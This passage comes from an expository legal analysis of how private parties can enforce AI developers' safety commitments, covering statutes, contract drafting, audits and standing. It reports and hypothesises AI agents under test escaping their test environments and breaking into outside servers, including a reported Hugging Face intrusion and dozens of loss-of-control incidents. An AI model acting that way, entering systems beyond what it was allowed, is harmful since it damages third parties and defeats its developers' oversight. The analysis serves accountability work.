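# Private Enforcement of AI Developers' Safety Commitments: Standing, Attribution, Compensation Funds and Conditional Payments

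## What AI developers have promised and who can enforce it

Private enforcement of AI safety commitments is enforcement begun by a person, company or organisation rather than a public authority. A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to do or not do something to reduce the risk from its AI systems. A developer is the company that trains a model, not the businesses that deploy or use it. The leading developers have published many such commitments since 2023, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written parts of them into law. Public officials hold nearly all of the new legal powers, so a person or company harmed by a broken commitment usually has to seek a remedy elsewhere.

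Suppose a developer publishes a policy of testing its models' hacking ability only on machines with no internet connection. An engineer leaves a connection open, and an AI agent under test (a model that can take actions on a computer by itself) breaks into a freight company's servers and corrupts its booking system. Repairs and lost business cost the freight company $2 million. It has never bought anything from the developer. This example is invented, but it resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

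The freight company can point to a promise and a loss, but it has no obvious legal claim connecting the two. It has no contract with the developer, so it cannot simply sue for breach of contract. It might argue that the developer was careless or that the published policy misled the public, and plaintiffs in several 2026 lawsuits against AI developers have made similar arguments. Whether any of these arguments succeeds depends on general law that long predates large AI models.

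### The basic legal terms

Public enforcement is action by an authority, such as a state attorney general, the chief legal officer of an American state. In private enforcement, the claimant needs standing, the legal entitlement to bring that particular claim before a court or tribunal. When legislators write a statute, they can include a private right of action, which lets private parties sue over violations, or rule one out.

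A claimant who wins may get damages, which are money to compensate for the loss, or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. A civil penalty is money that a wrongdoer pays to the state, and its size need not match anyone's loss. In the example, damages would repay the freight company's $2 million, and an injunction would make the developer disconnect its test machines. If the developer paid a civil penalty of $1 million, the freight company would receive none of it.

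### The commitments and their enforcers at the end of 2026

| Commitment | Status | Who may enforce it | Highest sanction | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Voluntary in origin; state laws now attach to those of the largest developers | Nobody under the framework alone; attorneys general under the state laws below | None of its own | Outsiders ordinarily get no right to sue |
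| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Voluntary | Nobody | None | No right to sue |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Nobody | None | No right to sue |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Act expressly creates no private right of action |
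| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Act expressly creates no private right of action |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No damages claim in the Act; consumer organisations may bring collective actions |
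| EU code of practice for those models | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | European Commission, through the Act | None of its own | No right to sue |

Company frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describe how developers test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. Each company can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds set in advance. The companies agreed to no penalty for breaking these promises.

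President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes a promise that fits the freight company's case almost exactly, that each company will "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not a law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets up no common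 government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories allowed that it might later make sense to put the steps into law.

The three state laws go further, by an unusual method. California's SB 53 applies its main duties to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The penalty section, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, makes the developer liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last provision lets the Attorney General sue over what would otherwise be a voluntary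 promise, without having to show that the breach hurt anyone.

The weakness of this method is that the company still decides what to promise. California's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) explains that the bill sets no particular standard for the framework and asks developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of breach by promising little. It may also change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

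The freight company's $2 million loss is also far smaller than the harm the legislators had in mind. The definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack describe a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Attorney General could still act if the developer's catastrophic-risk framework included the rule about disconnected machines, since breach of the framework is enough. If the developer had put the rule in a blog post or product page instead, this part of the law would not cover it, although a false statement about catastrophic risk might be a separate violation.

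The developer might not even have to report what happened. A loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft, described in the earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), also covered loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", which would have included the freight company's case. Removing that phrase affects private claims as well as public ones, because an official report is often an outsider's first sign that a particular developer was involved. But even under that draft, a victim could not have counted on reading a report, because California, like New York and Illinois, has exempted incident reports from its public records law.

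The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that amendments had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, among other changes meant to address opponents' objections. The July draft had left the penalty amount blank but already allowed only the Attorney General to sue, so the summer's negotiations over sanctions were about the size of a public penalty, not about a claim for victims.

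New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also weakened after its introduction. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, set penalties of up to 5% of the computing cost of training the developer's frontier models for a first violation and up to 15% for a later one. For a developer that had spent $2 billion on such training, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill also contained a small private remedy: an employee who suffered retaliation for raising safety concerns could receive up to $10,000 from the penalty and ask a court for an injunction. The governor signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment lowered the caps from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, which Morrison Foerster's *New York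 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents as a move towards the Californian penalties. The final text omits the employee remedy.

Under that final text, also from the New York State Senate, nothing in the act is to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action" over its violation. A separate section preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". Together, the two provisions mean that the freight company cannot sue over a violation of the RAISE Act, but keeps any claim it would have had without the act. The developer may argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm.

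Illinois adopted the same pair of provisions in SB 315, according to the Senate's version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. A summary of the signed act by the technology vendor Carahsoft confirms that the penalties match New York's, that only the Attorney General may enforce them, and that there is no private right of action. Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An outsider cannot sue over a bad audit itself but might well want to use it as evidence in another claim.

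It is unsettled whether private litigants may use violations of SB 315 to support other claims, for instance under general consumer protection statutes. The law firm Akerman called this an open question shortly before the act was signed. The Legal Examiner writes that the act provides no legal avenue for people whom AI has hurt financially or physically. That is true of the act itself, but such people may still have other claims because the legislators deliberately preserved older remedies.

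The two laws also differ in territorial reach. The Future of Privacy Forum points out in its *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) that SB 53 is not explicitly limited to developers based in California, while the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This difference will seldom matter for the largest developers, whose models are available almost everywhere, but it could matter for a model still in internal testing, like the one in the example.

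Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The Act's highest fines, 7% or €35 million, are for practices it bans, such as social scoring.) For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Developers may sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties, and the Commission considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

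The AI Act gives the freight company no claim for damages either. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model may complain to the Commission's AI Office about the model's provider, but the freight company is not one of them. Article 110 does allow some private enforcement by adding the Act to the laws that approved consumer organisations may enforce through collective actions where a breach harms consumers' collective interests. The freight company's customers, whose bookings disappeared, might conceivably benefit from such an action, but the company itself is not a consumer.

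Congress could still change the American rules. At the end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement among the federal attempts to override state AI laws, none of them a statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported a Utah legislator's complaint that a three-year bar on state action would be "a lifetime in AI". The most important part of the bill for private enforcement may be that it preserves generally applicable law. Claims for carelessness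 or deception rest on that law, so they could outlast the state AI statutes.

### Two meanings of compensation

None of the three state laws earmarks its penalties for victims. Illinois, for example, pays them into a fund that its Attorney General's office holds. A private scheme has to do better, but the word "compensation" causes some confusion here because it has two meanings.

Compensation usually means money paid to victims, in an amount based on their losses. A court may award it as damages, or it may come from a compensation fund, which is a pool of money collected under set rules to pay eligible victims. In discussions of AI commitments, the word can also mean a compliance-conditioned payment, which is money paid, withheld or returned depending on whether a developer is found to have kept its commitment. For instance, a developer might deposit $10 million with a trustee and get it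 back each year that an auditor finds no breach. The amount of such a payment depends on the developer's conduct, so it can fall due even when nobody has suffered a loss.

A developer that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, but victims' compensation may not be enough if the developer pays for only part of that harm. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a commitment costs a developer $2 million, and breaking it creates a 5% chance of $100 million in losses to outsiders. The expected harm is $5 million, so society is better off if the developer keeps the commitment. But if victims manage to trace the harm, prove their case and collect only one time in ten, the developer's expected bill is $500,000, and it expects to save $1.5 million by breaking the commitment.

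A conditional payment can close that gap. If an auditor has a 50% chance of discovering the breach, a deposit of more than $3 million, forfeited on discovery, makes it cheaper for the developer to comply. A $1 million civil penalty with a 50% chance of enforcement adds only $500,000 to the expected cost of the breach, so the developer would still save $1 million by breaching. Real numbers will differ, and nobody knows the true chance that a victim would succeed. The calculation also assumes that the developer weighs costs carefully, which isn't true of an engineer who forgets to unplug a cable. Still, it shows why the size of a victim's loss is a poor guide to the payment needed for deterrence when most victims never collect.

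A conditional payment alone has the opposite defect. In the same example, if the $100 million loss occurs, the $3 million deposit covers at most 3% of it, and nothing requires the deposit to go to the victims. A designer who wants developers to keep their promises and the freight company to be repaid will therefore probably need both kinds of money. The same developer may provide both, but each needs its own rules on what triggers a payment, how large it is and who receives it.

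### The order of the designer's tasks

The designer of a scheme has to begin with the wording of the commitment. A judge or auditor can measure almost nothing in "We test models safely", but can tell whether a developer has broken a rule against testing models' hacking abilities on a machine with an internet connection. It makes sense to decide who may enforce the duty only once the duty is clear. The designer must then find out whether existing law gives the freight company a claim and, if not, whether a contract or a new statute could.

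A company with a right to sue still needs to know whom to sue, so the next step is technical attribution, which means establishing which model carried out the action and who was running it. Causation comes after that, because the developer identified may have broken a relevant promise without causing the loss. For example, the freight company's servers may have been so badly protected that another intruder had already corrupted the booking system.

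Someone has to finance the payments before a large loss occurs, because the developer may be unable to pay afterwards, and someone has to decide claims and set the amounts. Payments that depend on compliance come late in the order because they need a precise duty and a trusted finding of breach, and because their size is hard to set without knowing how much of the harm victims can recover for themselves. If the developer, its servers and the freight company are in three different countries, the designer must also ask whether a private claim can cross those borders or whether one government would have to take the matter up with another.

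## Turning a promise into an enforceable duty

A typical safety framework contains a sentence like "We will not deploy a model above capability threshold T without safeguards S." A capability threshold is a level of skill, for instance at hacking, above which the developer considers a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. A judge applying this commitment would need to determine which company "we" refers to, what counts as deploying, and who measures T.

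*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023. The promises gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the researchers broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence on each. The average score was 53%. A low score doesn't prove a breach, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish any evidence. Splitting up a promise also helps only if an outsider can check each part, and some of the questions were still too vague for that, such as whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams.

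### Rewriting the promise

We can try out better wording on the earlier example, in which an AI agent damaged a freight company's servers during a hacking test. Suppose T is a score on a set of hacking tasks, and S includes a test machine with no internet connection.

The promise should name a legal entity instead of using "we", or the developer may argue that a different company in its group ran the test. California's suit against OpenAI names both OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The promise should also specify who can rely on it. "Anyone whose computer systems the model enters without permission" would cover the freight company but not a worried citizen who has lost nothing.

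The trigger is harder to define because "deploy" suggests release to customers, and a model can do damage before that. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and running in an internal test. The duty should therefore begin when the developer runs the model.

The threshold may be unclear too. Anthropic (2026) wrote that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A drafter can deal with this by deciding in advance whom an unclear result counts against. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, for example, if the company could not show that a model was safely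 below a threshold, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

The remaining elements are the action, the deadline, the record, the power to make changes and the consequence of a breach. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft federal bill, covers several of them. It would require large developers to publish how they measure their thresholds, what they will do when a model reaches one, and who is responsible. Developers could redact sensitive passages but would have to keep a complete copy for five years.

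With all the elements in place, the promise might read:

> Developer Inc. owes this duty to anyone whose computer systems one of its models enters without permission. An outside tester will give each new model the 20 hacking tasks in Annex A. Developer Inc. will run the model only with the safeguards in Annex B until it has taken the test, and will keep them in place if it completes five or more tasks. For internal tests, these safeguards include a machine with no internet connection. The head of security will inspect the machine within the 24 hours before each internal test, sign a record of the inspection and keep it for five years. If anyone finds a connection, Developer Inc. will stop the test within an hour and warn the owners of affected systems within three days. A change that weakens this duty takes effect 90 days after publication and never applies to a model already trained. If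 Developer Inc. breaks this duty, it will pay for the resulting damage, and a court may order it to stop running the model.

A judge could apply most of this without deciding whether the model was dangerous. In the freight company's case, the judge would ask whether the machine had a connection and whether the head of security had signed the record. A claimant would still have to prove causation because of the words "resulting damage."

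Precise rules have drawbacks. A model might complete only four of the 20 tasks and still break into a company, and a developer might be tempted to train its models to fail the test. Anthropic stopped listing specific controls for future models in 2026 because it found such lists "overly rigid". Under its current policy, it looks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Courts apply broad standards such as "reasonable care", but they need expert witnesses to do so, and the results are harder to predict. A careful drafter would probably write a precise rule for the known danger and add a general duty of care to cover other dangers.

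### OpenAI's disputes over its own framework

Better drafting could prevent disputes like the one over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the framework required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, violating both its own framework and California's SB 53.

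OpenAI denied violating California's new AI safety law, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

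OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters meant, but OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own model against it, without an agreed test. The wording proposed above would have counted the missing measurement against OpenAI.

A second dispute followed the Hugging Face break-in. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at the "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models involved appeared to have reached that level. But the threshold mentions exploits (working methods of attack) "of all severity levels", and the Midas Project's founder conceded that the attack might not have shown that full range. OpenAI did not say whether the models met the threshold, but it promised a technical report.

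### The legal forms and the proof they demand

The same promise can bind a developer strongly or hardly at all, depending on its legal form.

| Legal form | What the claimant must prove | Who may change the promise | Usual result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | A false or misleading claim of fact that mattered to its audience | The developer | Injunction, repayment or penalty, depending on the law used |
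| Contract | An agreement, a breach and, for damages, a loss | Both parties, unless the contract lets one do it alone | Damages, sometimes an order to perform |
| Statute tied to the framework | What the framework required at the time, and a departure from it | The developer, within the statute's limits | Civil penalty |
| Court-approved settlement | A clear order and a failure to obey it | The judge | Fines or other sanctions for contempt of court |

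A public statement does not by itself create a duty to keep it. The law of deceptive practices punishes companies for misleading people, so a claimant has to identify a statement of fact and show that it was misleading. Courts distinguish statements of fact from "puffery", the American legal term for praise so vague that no sensible person would rely on it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that its "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity", which a claimant would struggle to prove false. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its "full testing and governance process" is a better target, because company records should show whether it was true.

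Promises about the future are also harder to challenge than descriptions of current practice, because they may have been honest when the developer made them. If a developer says "We will not deploy above T without S" but does so a year later, the claimant usually has to show that the developer never intended to keep the promise, or that the promise implied something false about the present, such as that S already existed. By contrast, the description "We test hacking ability only on disconnected machines" is misleading on the day of publication if engineers routinely leave the connections open.

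Public authorities are already using this theory. California's complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. A separate complaint by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs relies on that state's deceptive-practices statute. Both states' claims remain allegations. The freight company would have a harder time than either state if the law required it to show that it relied on the statement, because it had probably never read the developer's policy.

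A claimant suing for breach of contract must prove that the promise was broken, but not that anyone was misled. A bank buying access to a model could insist on the rewritten clause. If the wording were unclear, a court would interpret it and might, as a last resort, read it against the company that drafted it. By contrast, Anthropic's 2025 policy left unintended ambiguities to its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The bank would have to watch for a term that incorporates the developer's policy "as updated from time to time", because the developer could then weaken its duty by changing the policy. An outsider such as the freight company could normally enforce the contract only if the parties had meant the contract to benefit that outsider.

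A statute like SB 53 requires less proof, since a departure from the framework is enough, but the promise must be in that framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that it is voluntary and that the company handles SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may therefore fall outside the Californian duty. Ball's draft would treat a violation of its publication rules as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the Federal Trade Commission could punish, but its section on frameworks does not expressly require developers to follow what they publish.

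A court-approved settlement, often called a consent decree, begins with a lawsuit. The parties negotiate terms and a judge makes them a court order, which the developer cannot change by editing its website. But to have the developer held in contempt, the claimant must usually prove disobedience by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case. People outside the lawsuit generally can't enforce the order, so the freight company would want to be a party or to have the settlement give it that right.

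Judges also need terms they can supervise. A plaintiff in Hawaii, writing in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, wanted a court to halt OpenAI's activities there until the company carried out safety measures it had announced. One was its earlier commitment to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research, which an accountant could check once the parties had defined "resources". Another demand, restoring "meaningful oversight", would be much harder to verify.

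A promise may also be evidence in a negligence claim. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already matter in such cases because American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, even if nobody in the industry takes them. They cite a 1932 ruling against the owner of a tugboat that had no working radio. Few tugs carried one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By the same reasoning, a developer's own rule about disconnected machines could help the freight company show that the precaution was known and affordable. The rule would not settle the case, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. The argument also rests on general principles, since the paper cites no ruling against an AI developer.

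### How a right to revise can empty a promise

An outsider could have checked much of the pledge to pause training in Anthropic's May 2025 policy. The pledge applied if a model in training became as capable as one that needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft, and those protections were not in place. In that case, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

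The same document allowed the company to change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a change, and the board could approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic then had only to publish the new version before it took effect. A footnote added that if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards".

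Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, replaced the pledge with narrower ones. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in developing a highly capable model, it will delay work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. The policy's more ambitious safety measures became industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

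Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective from 8 July 2026, adds that in other cases the company "would strongly consider pausing". A claimant would struggle to prove a breach of that, since a single serious meeting might satisfy it. The condition about a significant lead is not much easier for a claimant to use, because it depends on what the company believes.

Anthropic gave substantial reasons for the rewrite. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful may set the pace. It also doubted that it could meet the highest security levels alone, and cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that called one of them "currently not possible". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, judged it better to be honest about such limits than to keep promises that the company wouldn't follow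 in practice. But it warned that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Even if Anthropic's reasons are good, a promise that the developer can withdraw at will is worth little more to outsiders than a promise to announce the withdrawal. In contract law, such a promise may be "illusory" and therefore not binding.

A developer can also revise its policy to remove a duty soon after breaching it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). In response, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is a sensible explanation for a three-day delay, but the change removed the clear deadline that had exposed the lapse. Revisions can also strengthen a policy. The April 2026 version gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside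 reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports.

The drafter should therefore let a developer strengthen a safeguard immediately, but require it to give notice before weakening one, keep existing models under the old rule and, ideally, get the consent of someone outside the company. SB 53's rule on changes is looser, so a developer that weakens a safeguard before releasing a model may avoid breaching its framework.

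### How a breach comes to light

The freight company may know that someone damaged its servers without knowing that a developer had broken a promise. Published documents are sometimes enough to show a broken promise. The Midas Project built its case against OpenAI by comparing its framework with what OpenAI had disclosed about the new model. This works only if the developer has publicly described its safeguards.

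Audits can reveal more, depending on what the auditor has to examine. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but under the policy this review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could find that the head of security had never signed the inspection record, but might not check the cable itself. The company also promises an outside review when a risk report covers highly capable models and is significantly redacted. Those reviewers may publish their criticisms, including of the company's conduct during the review. An audit would help a victim most if the auditor had to test the safeguard itself and publish any failure.

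Incident reports are faster if developers make them promptly, but often they haven't. AI companies disclosed a series of agent break-outs weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In September 2026, OpenAI published a new disclosure framework that favours reporting incidents even when their significance is uncertain. It has also asked California to make developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would create records of the kind of incident that hurt the freight company.

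Employees may know of a breach before outsiders do. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report one anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation and to give the board quarterly updates. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board, but it only "may" tell the public. A drafter who wants victims to benefit should replace "may" with "will", at least where the breach has affected someone else's systems.

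In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but a judge may dismiss a complaint that has too few facts before that stage begins. The freight company may therefore be unable to obtain the test logs because it needs facts from them to write an adequate complaint. Public authorities can often demand information before they sue. California's Attorney General served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in October 2026, and his complaint in November said that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. A clause requiring the developer to give its records to anyone with evidence of an intrusion would help the freight company.

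### Whether enforceable promises make developers promise less

Enforcement can deter developers from making promises by raising the expected cost. Suppose a developer expects a voluntary promise to earn it $1 million in goodwill and sees a 5% chance that it will break the promise by accident. It will make the promise if a breach costs nothing, but if a breach leads to a $40 million claim, the expected cost is $2 million and the developer is better off not promising. More honest and careful developers may be the first to stop making promises, because they take the risk of a breach seriously.

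It is hard to tell how much of this has happened. Anthropic dropped its pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it blamed competition, ambiguous thresholds and the political climate, and did not mention liability. It also keeps its legal duties in a separate document, which is at least consistent with wanting to be ambitious in one document and cautious in the other.

Little is lost if the threat of enforcement deters developers from making promises they would have broken anyway. But some unenforceable promises do change behaviour. Anthropic says its earlier policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, and it suggests that a scheme that scared developers out of making promises would also prevent some useful ones.

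The usual reply is that a legal minimum prevents the retreat, because a developer can't withdraw a promise the law requires it to make. A minimum also helps with Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, since competitors would have to meet it too. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August 2026 for California to strengthen it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

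The reply works only if the minimum requires something substantive. SB 53 requires little, and the Midas Project's founder described its demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". A useful minimum would require the terms that a cautious lawyer would remove first: a measurable trigger, a record that outsiders can obtain, and a limit on weakening the rule after a model has met the trigger.

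The objection still holds for promises beyond the minimum, so a designer has to make those promises worth the risk to developers. One way is to limit liability for honest mistakes. Ball's draft, for example, would excuse minor defects in meeting its publication deadlines if the developer had made a substantial good-faith effort and corrected them within 30 days of discovery. Such a rule would suit a missing signature on the inspection record, but not an open internet connection that had already let an agent into someone else's servers.

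## Who can sue under existing law

The freight company can enforce even a well-worded duty only if a court will hear its claim. American judges decide whether a claimant has standing before they consider whether the developer did anything wrong, and their decision can depend on which court the claimant chooses. A federal judge would probably turn away a safety charity whose only loss is the time its staff spent responding to an attack on somebody else, but a California state judge might let the case continue. This is probably one reason nonprofits filed two suits against AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court in autumn 2026.

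### The federal test

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court set out a three-part test for this in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The claimant must have an injury, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a court order must be likely to repair or prevent it (redressability). The injury must be concrete, personal to the claimant, and already present or imminent. The environmentalists in *Lujan* failed because two of their members had no actual plans to return to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see endangered animals, and only hoped to do so "some day".

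The freight company would easily have standing. It lost $2 million, the developer's agent damaged its servers, and a damages award would compensate it. At this stage, the company would need to show only a plausible causal link and could leave full proof for later.

In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a broken rule is not an injury in itself. TransUnion, a credit agency, had put misleading alerts on the files of 8,185 people, marking them as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. It had sent 1,853 of those files to other businesses, and those people could sue for damages. The other 6,332 could not, because no outsider had seen their alerts, even though TransUnion had breached the same statutory duty towards them. A risk of future harm may justify an injunction if it is imminent and substantial, but it does not on its own justify damages. Someone who can show only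 that a developer broke a safety commitment is in much the same position as the 6,332 people who could not sue for damages.

Nonprofits used to get around this problem by treating their own spending as the injury. The U.S. Supreme Court made that much harder in 2024 with *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, in which doctors and medical associations challenged looser federal rules on the abortion drug mifepristone. The associations said they had paid for studies, petitions and public education, diverting resources from other work, according to Duane Morris' *Supreme Court Puts an End to “Resource Drain” Standing*. The justices unanimously ruled that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing".

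They did not overrule *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), which allowed a housing organisation to sue a landlord who had lied to Black renters about vacancies, because the lies had interfered directly with the organisation's counselling service. An AI nonprofit might fit this exception if it advised customers on which models were safe and a developer had given it false test results. A nonprofit that only campaigned against the developer probably wouldn't.

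### The Hawaii suit

In September 2025, a federal judge in Hawaii applied the test to a suit against OpenAI by Hunt, the Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate who had set out his demands in Scientific American. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises his five claims. He alleged public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares), defective design, negligent design and failure to warn, and he relied on the public trust doctrine, under which a state must protect certain resources for its people.

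Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. The judge disagreed and dismissed the whole complaint for lack of standing on 17 September 2025, without deciding whether OpenAI's products were safe. Hunt had until 8 October to rewrite four of his five claims, but he could not bring back the public trust claim because that doctrine binds governments, not private companies.

A larger risk would not necessarily have given Hunt standing. The judge cited an earlier Supreme Court ruling that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Suppose Hunt had relied on the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Hunt would still have had to show that the harm was close, that OpenAI in particular would cause it, and that it threatened him in a way the law treats as personal. A danger to everybody fits this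 test poorly, because judges designed it to keep general political complaints out of court.

The Supreme Court has rejected the argument that somebody must be able to sue over a danger to everybody. Midpage's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) lists among that case's authorities *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), which held that claimants do not gain standing just because nobody else could sue. On this view, legislators and public officials have to provide the remedy for a shared danger.

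### Why California is different

The Constitution's limit on federal courts does not bind state courts. In California, the most useful law for outsiders is the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under its "unlawful" branch, a claimant can base a UCL case on the breach of another statute, even one that gives the claimant no right to sue.

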